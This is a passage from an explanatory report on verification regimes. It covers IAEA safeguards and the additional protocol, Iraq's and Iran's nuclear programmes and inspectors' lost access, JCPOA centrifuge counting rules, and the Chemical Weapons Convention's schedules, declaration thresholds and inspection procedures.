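After the war, United Nations Security Council resolution 687 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In its first declaration, in April 1991, the government did not mention enrichment. In June, inspectors followed a convoy carrying calutron parts away from a military site and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Samples from Tuwaitha also contained traces of enriched uranium. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. By then it had produced only about a kilogram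 of enriched uranium, most of it far below weapon grade. Despite their almost unlimited access, the inspectors still had no complete declaration four years later. They learned of the crash programme only in August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan and the government, expecting him to talk, disclosed more.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's original rule on new plants, Code 3.1, required a state to provide design information only 180 days before a plant was due to receive nuclear material, so the state could lawfully build most of the plant in secret. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors modified the code to require the information as soon as the state decides to build. In 1997 the Board approved the model additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

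Under the protocol, a state also reports its uranium mines and ore-processing plants, larger stocks of uranium that is not yet pure enough for full accounting, and its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. It must also report the manufacture of certain equipment, including electromagnetic separators of the kind Iraq built. These reports let the agency check whether a state's activities are consistent with one another, for instance whether it mines far more uranium than its declared plants can use, but they do not form a second material balance.

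*Complementary access* is the right to visit places outside the routine inspection points. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. At a laboratory or equipment factory that holds no nuclear material, the agency can seek access only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and normally has to let the state explain first. It may also ask to take environmental samples at any location it names, but a state that cannot provide access may offer a neighbouring place or another way of answering the question. Under the protocol, the agency shall not "mechanistically or systematically" verify the additional information, so these visits are selective.

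Environmental sampling works because handling uranium almost always releases dust. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for uranium particles and measures their isotopes. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, weighing a few trillionths of a gram, can show how highly the uranium was enriched, even years after the equipment has gone. It does not show who enriched the uranium or where. In 2003, samples from Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz contained highly enriched particles. Iran said the contamination had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the agency's later analysis of Pakistani components largely supported this explanation.

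The protocol would probably have exposed the work at Tuwaitha if it had been in force in Iraq. Iraq would have had to describe every building there, and it could not have removed large magnets and all the uranium dust at two hours' notice. Tarmiya would have been harder to find because it was not part of a declared nuclear site. Inspectors would have needed a reason to name it, such as a tip from an intelligence service.

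### What the agency can conclude about a whole state

The IAEA's stronger finding, called the *broader conclusion*, is that all of a state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. Only a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol can receive it. The agency draws this conclusion afresh each year from its own inspection results, satellite images, trade data and published research.

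In 2024 the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time. A table by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, shows that 71 of them were under *integrated safeguards*, in which the IAEA combines the two sets of rights and can often reduce routine inspections. A state that accepts wider access may therefore receive fewer visits to its ordinary reactors.

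For a state without an additional protocol, the IAEA can conclude at most that declared material has remained in peaceful activities. It drew this conclusion for all 45 states in this group for 2023. For 2024 it could not do so for 14 of them, or for one state with an additional protocol, because those 15 states still used the original small quantities protocol. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with additional protocols in force, including six whose safeguards agreements were not comprehensive.

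Iran applied an additional protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021, but never ratified it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material until Iran applies the protocol again. Since the attacks of June 2025, even the more limited conclusion that Iran has diverted no declared material has been in doubt. In January 2026 the agency told Iran that it could not reach that conclusion without reports and access.

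### Iran's uranium after June 2025

The agency's last estimate of Iran's stockpile is for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its attacks. Iran then had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the other 8 kilograms from Iran's reports and the plants' operating records. Weapon designs usually use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60%. The 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities.

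The material is also compact. Iran kept it as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when heated. The stock enriched to 60% weighs about 650 kilograms in this form and, without its containers, would take up around 130 litres, less than many bathtubs hold. Satellite images can show a lorry at a tunnel entrance but not whether it is carrying uranium.

Inspectors left Iran by the end of June 2025, and in July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran then admitted inspectors to several undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, as the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records. On 20 November, the IAEA Board adopted a resolution requesting information about the enriched uranium stockpile, and Iran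 declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. In February 2026, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran did not agree. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. Verification stopped until 1 June, when inspectors returned only to the Bushehr power plant.

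### A disputed promise of access

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 to end the war and open 60 days of talks. The text in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) has no separate clause on inspectors' access. Under paragraph 8, the two countries will agree on a mechanism for dealing with the enriched uranium. It must at least include *down-blending* (diluting the uranium with less enriched material) where the uranium is stored, under the agency's supervision. Under paragraph 9, Iran will keep its nuclear programme as it is until there is a final deal.

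The two sides soon disagreed about what this required. In Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026), the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, argued that the parties could not comply unless the agency had access and could carry out inspections. Two days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said that Iran had no plans to admit inspectors, and Tehran indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal was reached and sanctions were lifted. Grossi was right that the agency cannot supervise dilution without seeing the uranium, but paragraph 8 links the mechanism to a schedule that the parties had yet to negotiate, so the text gave him little basis for demanding access at once. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, Iran also wanted to keep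 the diluted uranium, while President Trump still appeared to want it shipped abroad.

The agency also has no access to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report of 13 November 2026 described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex. Iran stopped applying the modified Code 3.1 in 2021, although the agency maintains that it had no right to do so. If Iran had followed the code, the agency would have received design information when Iran decided to build the plant.

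Iran argues that the attacks and the threat of more make normal inspections impossible. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes a November statement in which Iran said it had no solid guarantee that inspection findings would not be used "for further attacks", since the United States sits on the Board and would learn of them. The four Western powers answered that there was no technical obstacle to access and accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's fear is plausible, because verifying where the uranium is would also identify a target. But the agency cannot account for the material without knowing its location, so a promise of confidentiality would only partly solve the problem.

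By late November the talks were deadlocked, and the IAEA had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. In December the head of Iran's nuclear programme said that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

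### Repairing a lost baseline

Once inspectors lose continuity of knowledge over a uranium cylinder, their last measurement shows only what it held on the day they measured it. Someone may since have moved the cylinder, replaced its contents or enriched them further. A new measurement can establish what the cylinder holds now, but not what happened to uranium that is no longer there.

The agency has told Iran that a new baseline requires a special report on its highly enriched and low-enriched uranium, along with updated design information for the damaged facilities. Inspectors then need access to check both. Grossi said in June that the first task would be to see whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing. If the cylinders are undamaged and in the reported places, the work is fairly routine. Inspectors can weigh them, measure the uranium's enrichment with radiation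 detectors and send samples to a laboratory.

Damaged cylinders would be much harder to account for. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, and the solid products could be scattered through rubble under a collapsed tunnel. Iran might report in good faith that it cannot recover some of the uranium, or it might blame the bombing for the absence of uranium it has hidden. One significant quantity is about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, so losing a tenth of the stock would leave more than that in doubt. Before the attacks, the unverified part was 8 kilograms, less than a fifth of a significant quantity.

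Finding all 440.9 kilograms would not show what Iran has enriched since. Iran also had more than 6,000 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5%, which could serve as feed for further enrichment, and in February 2021 the agency lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. A full baseline therefore has to cover Iran's activities as well as the old stock. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* recommends that the United States seek Iran's adherence to the additional protocol and a clear time limit for answering requests for access.

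South Africa shows that a cooperative state can rebuild such a record. It joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly dismantling its nuclear weapons, and inspectors had to reconstruct years of enrichment from plant records, where they initially found apparent discrepancies. In 1993 the government, which wanted the agency to believe its account, disclosed the weapons programme and gave inspectors wider access to sites, records and staff. None of the plants had been bombed, and the agency found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

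Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned four years later. While they were away, the IAEA continued to verify the declared uranium at Tuwaitha about once a year, but it could not check for new work elsewhere. By March 2003 inspectors had made more than 200 nuclear inspections, largely closed the gap in their knowledge, and reported no evidence of a revived weapons programme. Their findings did not persuade the United States and its allies, which invaded that month. The allies' own searches later found no such programme either.

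### Whether material is the wrong object

One objection to regulating nuclear material is that it failed in both Iraq and Iran. Iraq's secret uranium was never recorded in any material account, and photographs of machine parts helped expose the programme. Iran's most dangerous stock is small enough to hide almost anywhere. An agreement that regulates larger objects, such as enrichment plants, might seem safer.

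Incomplete declarations and lack of access explain why inspectors missed or lost nuclear material in Iraq and Iran more convincingly than the choice to regulate material rather than equipment or sites. Iraq hid its calutrons as successfully as its uranium, and Iran has kept inspectors from learning where the Isfahan plant is. An agreement on equipment or sites would have needed the same complete declarations and the same right to enter buildings. Satellites can still photograph a missile silo after inspectors have to leave, but an enrichment plant can be hidden in a tunnel. Uranium is in one way easier to detect than equipment, because its dust can reveal an activity after the machines are gone.

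A stronger objection to safeguards concerns what they permit. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to declare its uranium but doesn't limit the quantity or the enrichment. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, and for four years inspectors measured the growing stock. Their reports accurately showed other governments how close Iran was coming to bomb material, but did nothing to slow its progress. To do that, an agreement has to limit the stock or the equipment that can enlarge it.

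## Centrifuges: counting equipment that can be reused

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium and limited its number of centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas to separate out the lighter uranium-235. Centrifuges are separate items, so inspectors can count them exactly, as they count fuel assemblies in a reactor. But a centrifuge can be reused after it has enriched a batch of uranium, so inspectors learn little from a correct count about what the owner has done with the machines.

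### Consumable material and reusable machines

Nuclear material changes while it is in the safeguards accounts, and it eventually leaves them. Paragraph 11 of the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, ends safeguards on material that is used up or diluted beyond recovery. Deciding what is beyond recovery requires some judgement, because plant waste contains small amounts of uranium or plutonium that someone could in principle extract. Fattah and Khlebnikov, in *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, addressed this problem for waste that an operator has measured and discarded.

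A centrifuge, like a computer chip that trains AI models, can be reused, whereas uranium-235 cannot go into a bomb once a reactor has split it. A centrifuge that has made reactor fuel for ten years can then start making bomb material, so it stays in the inventory until someone destroys it.

### A count of machines as an upper bound

The output of a set of machines depends on how many there are, how fast each one works and how long they run:

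output = machines × rate × time

In an example with invented numbers, a state declares a plant with 5,000 centrifuges, each of which can do 2 units of enrichment work a year, and the material for one bomb takes 6,000 units. If the plant runs all year, it can do 10,000 units, which is enough for one bomb. If it runs for only six months, it can do 5,000, which is not enough, and if it stands idle, it does none. Inspectors count 5,000 centrifuges in all three cases. If they also know the rate, they can calculate the most the plant could do in a year, but not how much it did.

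The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025) lists 125 full cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) as installed, of which 102 were enriching uranium. The other 23 were producing nothing, but Iran could bring them into use later. A state can also use such spare capacity as a threat. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Activates Centrifuges After IAEA Rebuke* describes how Iran's government ordered the "activation" of various advanced centrifuges in response to a censure by the IAEA's Board in November 2024.

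An error in a count of centrifuges matters more the longer the machines run. Suppose the state in the example also hides 500 machines, a tenth of the declared number, at another site. Together, these machines do 1,000 units of work a year, so they complete a sixth of the work for a bomb in the first year and all of it after six. By contrast, if inspectors overlook 800 grams of plutonium, a tenth of a significant quantity, it will still be a tenth of a significant quantity in six years.

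Rearranging the formula gives the number of hidden machines that would be enough for one bomb before anyone found them:

machines = work for one bomb ÷ (rate × time until discovery)

If inspectors or intelligence services would find a secret plant within a year, the state needs 6,000 ÷ (2 × 1) = 3,000 machines. If discovery takes two years, it needs 1,500. With a newer model that works four times as fast, it needs only 375 over the same two years. Inspectors who could once safely miss a plant of 2,000 machines would then have to detect one less than a fifth of that size.

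### Why ordinary safeguards do not count machines

The NPT applies safeguards to material. According to the IAEA's glossary, Article III covers equipment only through a condition on exports. No party may supply specialised equipment for processing or producing bomb-usable material to a state without nuclear weapons unless that material will be under safeguards. INFCIRC/153 also limits what the agency may ask about a plant to the minimum it needs to safeguard the material inside.

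Inspectors at an enrichment plant check its design and account for the uranium that enters it. Enrichment sorts atoms without creating or destroying them, so the measured amount of uranium-235 going in must match, within measurement error, the total in the enriched product, the depleted remainder and the equipment. Inspectors also check that the plant is not enriching uranium above the level the operator declared.

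This method can do without a register of machines because a centrifuge cannot make bomb material without uranium. If the accounts cover all the uranium in the country, a spare centrifuge in a storeroom poses no immediate danger. Another reason to leave the machines out is that examining each one closely could reveal details of its design. Companies treat centrifuge designs as trade secrets, and governments restrict them because another state could copy them.

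The argument fails if a state has undeclared uranium, as Iraq did. The additional protocol partly addresses this problem by requiring states to report on the manufacture of centrifuge components, but it does not require a numbered list of the machines they have made.

### What the Iran deal counted

Iran concluded the JCPOA with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Before the deal, Iran had over 16,000 centrifuges installed at its main enrichment plant at Natanz, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, and the plant could house more than 50,000. The ten-year enrichment limits were meant to ensure a *breakout time* of at least one year, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb.

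The JCPOA's *Annex I* contains separate rules for machines at work, machines in storage, components and uranium:

| Regulated object | Main rule | Duration from January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | At most 5,060, all of the oldest model, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Centrifuges at Fordow, an underground plant | At most 1,044 IR-1s, and no uranium on the site | 15 years |
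| Advanced models under test | Small numbers set for each model, such as a single IR-5 | 10 years |
| Surplus centrifuges in storage | Continuous monitoring by the IAEA | 15 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows, two specialised components | Numbering, counting and surveillance | 20 years |
| Enriched uranium | At most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of production and transfers | 25 years |

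The limits distinguish between models because a single total would have let Iran replace old machines with faster ones. Before the deal took effect, the parties had to agree on a common description of eight models and a procedure for measuring the performance of three of them. These measurements supply the rate in the formula. For two of the most advanced models, Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted uranium after each test so that testing would not add to its stock. It could design new models on computers, but needed the approval of the Joint Commission, the parties' supervisory body, before building a prototype for mechanical testing.

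The deal let Iran store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. Iran moved them, with much of their pipework, from the production halls to another hall at Natanz, where they were continuously monitored. This made the deal easier for Iran to accept, and inspectors could see at once if someone took a machine away. But Iran still had thousands of machines that it could reinstall if the deal collapsed, and monitoring would warn other governments of such a step without making it harder.

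Centrifuges break down, so the JCPOA needed rules for replacing them. If 500 of the 5,060 machines failed in a year but the operator reported 1,000 failures, it could take 1,000 replacements from storage and remove 500 working machines, while inspectors still counted 5,060 on the floor. The JCPOA therefore required the IAEA to confirm that a machine had failed before Iran removed it, and Iran could replace it only with another of the same model. Iran could not build new IR-1s until its spares fell to 500. After that, it could build them only at the average failure rate and could never hold more than 500 spares.

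Iran also had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and report every change. Inspectors could number and count these parts. Iran had to declare the machine tools that make them and let the agency monitor those tools continuously. A secret plant would need rotors, so a complete register of rotors would also limit how many centrifuges Iran could install there.

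Several of the limits would have loosened even if everyone had kept to the deal. After eight years, Iran could begin making up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced models, at first without rotors. A confidential plan obtained by the Associated Press set out the programme's expected growth in years 9 to 13. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) argued that the plan should never have been secret because it was an integral part of the limits. The cap of 5,060 machines was due to end in January 2026, but surveillance of rotors was to continue until 2036, so other governments would still have known how fast Iran was expanding its programme.

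### The loss of the centrifuge account

The United States withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped observing them altogether. The IAEA could no longer verify whether centrifuges remained in storage or how many rotor tubes and bellows Iran was making.

Many of the agency's cameras kept recording for another 16 months, but Iran withheld the recordings. In Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*, an Iranian envoy said the agency would not receive them until Iran returned to full compliance with the deal. Inspectors might still have been able to fill the gap later if the deal had been revived and the recordings were complete.

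The recordings were not complete. According to the Crisis Group, in September 2021 Iran let inspectors service their equipment everywhere except at a component workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, which it said was still under "security and judicial investigations". According to The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022), the gap in knowledge about Karaj lasted from June 2021 to January 2022, and it is doubtful that the agency can find out whether Iran diverted components during that time. In January 2022 inspectors sealed the production machines at Karaj, and two days later they set up cameras in a new workshop at Isfahan, according to the IAEA. Another workshop, at Natanz, started up in April. By then, as the IAEA (2022) told its members in June, the missing recordings had ruled out full continuity of knowledge about rotor and bellows production since February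 2021. The remaining recordings could still have helped inspectors check a later Iranian declaration for consistency.

That same month Iran decided to remove the equipment. On 9 June inspectors took down their cameras at the Tehran Research Centre and two component workshops at Isfahan and left the recordings there under seal, as Murphy (2022) reported for Reuters.

The agency's assessments then became more pessimistic. In September 2022 the IAEA (2022) expected "considerable challenges" in reconciling Iran's centrifuge inventory with the position before February 2021, even if Iran handed over every record and the recordings proved accurate. In November the IAEA (2022) still thought it could eventually establish a new baseline for future monitoring. By May 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about the production and current inventory of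 centrifuges, rotors and bellows.

Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in the declared enrichment plants, because the ordinary safeguards agreement gave them access to the uranium there. A September 2025 edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* reports that over 20,000 were installed before the June attacks. The agency did not know how many more Iran had built and kept elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) lists these uninstalled machines among the quantities inspectors still need to verify. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, some centrifuges likely survived the strikes.

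In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the JCPOA's "snapback" clause, which restored earlier United Nations resolutions against Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Those resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment. The IAEA Board's resolution that November also asked the agency to report on Iran's centrifuge inventories. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) could give no information on how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it was still making them. Iran could comply fully with its safeguards agreement and still have centrifuges in storage that nobody outside the country had counted.

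Missing records of centrifuges are harder to reconstruct than missing records of uranium. If an enrichment plant's records disappear, inspectors can estimate how much enriched uranium it made by measuring the depleted uranium left behind. A centrifuge workshop leaves no comparable residue. Inspectors can compare purchases of raw material with the number of finished parts, but they have to rely on the operator's figure for waste. A workshop that reports 1,000 good rotors and 200 rejects may have made 1,100 good ones and 100 rejects. If the operator has disposed of the scrap, inspectors can check the reported figures only against its own paperwork.

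### Exact counts of movable machines

While monitoring lasts, inspectors can number every centrifuge and rotor in the register and identify any that go missing, but they have no such check on machines outside it. An undeclared centrifuge gives off no radiation, and if it has never held uranium, it carries no uranium dust for inspectors to find. A state can also move it. In November 2020 Iran began operating 174 centrifuges in a new area at Natanz. The IAEA's director general, quoted by the Crisis Group, saw no significant increase in output because the machines had already been running elsewhere, but noted that the new location was outside the JCPOA's limits. Inspectors knew about that move, but a similar one from a secret store to a secret plant would not change the declared inventory.

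The total number of centrifuges also becomes less informative as models improve. In May 2025 only 42 of Iran's 125 full cascades consisted of IR-1s, the only model the JCPOA had allowed for enrichment, and the rest were newer types. Comparing the 20,000 machines of 2025 with the 16,000 at Natanz before the deal would therefore understate the growth in Iran's capacity. Inspectors have to know how fast each model enriches uranium as well as how many there are, and an operator can run a machine below its full speed while they measure it.

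Centrifuges made before an agreement are the hardest to account for. Once installed, workshop cameras can show how many machines a state makes, but for earlier production the register starts from the state's own declaration. If that declaration omits 500 machines, the register will remain 500 short even if every later count is correct. Early regulation helps because a state that has just begun to make centrifuges has few to hide. Any new agreement with Iran would follow more than five years of production that inspectors did not see.

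### When a treaty needs both accounts

Material accountancy alone is enough for most NPT parties. A country that runs a few reactors on imported fuel has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, so inspectors can concentrate on the fuel. Once a state enriches uranium itself, whether its centrifuges must also be counted depends on the treaty's purpose. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion, and an account of the uranium at declared plants serves that purpose. The JCPOA was meant to keep Iran a year away from a bomb, and that interval depends on both its stock of enriched uranium and its centrifuges.

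These invented numbers show why a treaty would need to cap both the machines and the stock of partly enriched uranium. With 5,000 machines doing 10,000 units of work a year, a state that starts with natural uranium needs about seven months to do the 6,000 units required for one bomb. If it already has a stock that represents 4,000 of those units, it needs only ten weeks. A cap on machines alone would let the state build up that stock lawfully. If the treaty capped only the stock, the state could install 50,000 machines and finish in about three weeks, starting from natural uranium.

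Accounting for both uranium and centrifuges also makes secret enrichment harder, because a hidden plant needs undeclared supplies of each. If a state had an independent one-in-three chance of concealing each, it would have a one-in-nine chance of concealing both. The extra cost is modest by the standards of arms control. The IAEA estimated the annual cost of verifying the JCPOA and Iran's additional protocol at €10.4 million.

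In practice the chances are not independent, because one government controls access to both. In February 2021 Iran stopped the monitoring of both rotor production and uranium ore concentrate on the same day. Uranium accounting at its declared plants continued for another four years, largely because the permanent safeguards agreement required it. The centrifuge rules had no legal basis outside the deal, so the agency lost its right to count the machines when Iran stopped applying the deal.

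## Scheduled chemicals and the plants that handle them

Few countries own uranium centrifuges, but almost every industrial country has plants that handle toxic chemicals or could be adapted to make them. Inspectors cannot visit every plant, and governments would not accept a ban on chemicals that go into plastics, inks and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bases its ban on what the owner of a chemical intends to do with it, and its routine inspections on lists of chemicals and how many tonnes a site handles in a year.

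### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the convention, reprinted in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, treats toxic chemicals and their *precursors*, the ingredients from which they are made, as chemical weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

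Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, and a waterworks may keep tonnes of it to disinfect drinking water. The same gas is a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops a cylinder of it on a town, as Syrian forces did.

Inspectors can check a stated purpose against the quantity held. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs grams of nerve agent. If it held half a tonne, mask testing would not explain the stock, and the state would be in breach even if nobody could prove that it planned to use the agent.

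Under Article II, the convention's three schedules list chemicals that states have identified for verification, but they do not define what a chemical weapon is. A *scheduled chemical* can be lawful. For example, doctors have long treated cancer with one of the nitrogen mustards, which are on the strictest list. A poison that is on none of the lists is still a chemical weapon if somebody acquires it to kill.

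Different bodies enforce the ban and the lists. Article VI requires each state to ensure that all toxic chemicals on its territory, listed or not, serve only permitted purposes, and Article VII requires it to make violations a crime. Police, customs officers and licensing officials do this work. Inspectors from the OPCW, the convention's own agency, make routine visits only to sites that exceed the tonnages in the treaty's annexes. Every state also has a national authority that collects companies' figures and passes them to the OPCW. Britain's is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

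### Three schedules and everything else

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX and the plant toxin ricin. States decide whether to list a chemical using the criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which include whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon and whether its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already on the list.

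The treaty's Verification Annex, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, allows a state to hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state that makes them must normally do so at a single small plant. Each reaction vessel there may hold no more than 100 litres, and all vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres combined. Inspectors can check these volumes whatever the plant is making. Other approved facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to report.

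Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists toxic chemicals, including the incapacitating agent BZ, and part B lists precursors such as thiodiglycol, which manufacturers also use in inks and dyes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes on a large scale. According to the *Annexure on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, a chemical may qualify if states have used it as a weapon, if it is toxic enough to serve as one, or if it is important in making other listed chemicals. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both weapons of the First World War, are on Schedule 3 because factories now use them to make plastics.

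One entry can cover a whole family of related chemicals, so the schedules cover many more chemicals than they have entries. The 2024 edition of NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* identifies 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023.

The last category, *other chemical production facilities*, has no list of chemicals. It covers plants that make *discrete organic chemicals*, meaning nearly all carbon compounds with a definite name and structure. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. Most of the remaining sites make harmless products, but some have versatile equipment that a state could convert to make weapons. The regulated object here is the plant and what it could do, although a tonnage threshold still decides which plants count.

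| Category | What the site does | Must declare above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Produces | Any amount at the single small plant; 100 g a year elsewhere | The same |
| Schedule 2, part A, chemicals marked with an asterisk (BZ) | Produces, processes or consumes | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | Produces, processes or consumes | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
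| Schedule 2, part B (thiodiglycol) | Produces, processes or consumes | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 (phosgene) | Produces | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other facilities | Produce unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The thresholds depend more on commercial use than on toxicity. Phosgene is lethal, but a site can make 29 tonnes of it a year without declaring it, because a lower limit would bring in many more ordinary factories. Thiodiglycol is far less poisonous, but fewer companies need it, so the negotiators could set a lower threshold without much cost to industry.

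### One factory under the rules

Suppose a factory in one year uses 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol to make inks and produces 25 tonnes of phosgene. It has to declare the thiodiglycol, because 6 tonnes is above the 1-tonne declaration threshold, but the OPCW cannot inspect the factory on that ground, because the amount is below the 10-tonne inspection threshold. The factory does not have to declare the phosgene or admit inspectors because of it, since the amount is under 30 tonnes.

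Different amounts would change the answer:

| Activity in one year | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol | Yes | No |
| Uses 14 tonnes of thiodiglycol | Yes | Yes |
| Makes 25 tonnes of phosgene | No | No |
| Makes 140 tonnes of phosgene | Yes | No |
| Makes 250 tonnes of phosgene | Yes | Yes |
| Buys and uses 5,000 tonnes of phosgene | No | No |

The last row follows from a difference between the schedules. Sites have to declare the Schedule 2 chemicals they make, process or consume, but only the Schedule 3 chemicals they make. The Schedule 2 rules also cover the previous three years, so if the factory used 14 tonnes of thiodiglycol in one year and then returned to 6, it would remain open to inspection for another three years.

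If the factory also made 300 tonnes of unscheduled dyes, it would count as an "other chemical production facility", and the OPCW could inspect it even though neither listed chemical was above its inspection threshold. The ban on chemical weapons applies whatever the quantity. If the owner meant to fill shells with the 25 tonnes of phosgene, the phosgene would be a chemical weapon, even though the routine rules would not have required the owner to declare it.

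### What inspectors may see

At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors check that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that the quantities match the declaration, and that nobody is diverting the declared chemical to a banned use. The rules in FAS let them follow the material through the plant, from the stores where ingredients arrive, along the feed lines and past the outside of the reaction vessels, to the storage tanks and the waste treatment area. They may see the control equipment and the records needed to rule out diversion, and they can have samples analysed for undeclared scheduled chemicals. The state gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspection may last up to 96 hours. No site receives more than two such inspections a year.

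For Schedule 3 sites and other facilities, the state receives 120 hours' notice, and the inspection lasts at most 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors see records only if the state agrees that this will help. Five days gives a plant a long time to clean equipment, although removing every trace of a chemical is difficult. The OPCW (2025) reports that states' consultations in 2024 included a proposal to lengthen the notice period further.

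Sampling is the most direct test of what a plant has made, but inspectors seldom use it. Six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling and analysis, as did 11 of 241 in 2015 and none in 2021 or 2022. On most visits, inspectors therefore judge a site from its layout, its equipment and the records they are allowed to see.

### How the OPCW chooses sites

The OPCW selects Schedule 2 sites for inspection according to risk, based on the chemical, the characteristics of the site and the results of earlier inspections. It times visits so that the operator cannot predict them. It selects Schedule 3 sites and other facilities at random, weighted for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site. If a site belongs to both categories, a visit under either one lowers its chance of being drawn again.

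The treaty also caps the number of these randomly drawn inspections that a state must accept each year at three plus 5% of its declared sites in the two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 40 such sites can receive up to five inspections, so each site has on average at most a 12.5% chance of a visit. For a state with 1,000 sites, the formula would allow 53 inspections, but the ceiling of 20 lowers the average chance to at most 2%.

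| Category | Declared sites, end of 2024 | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
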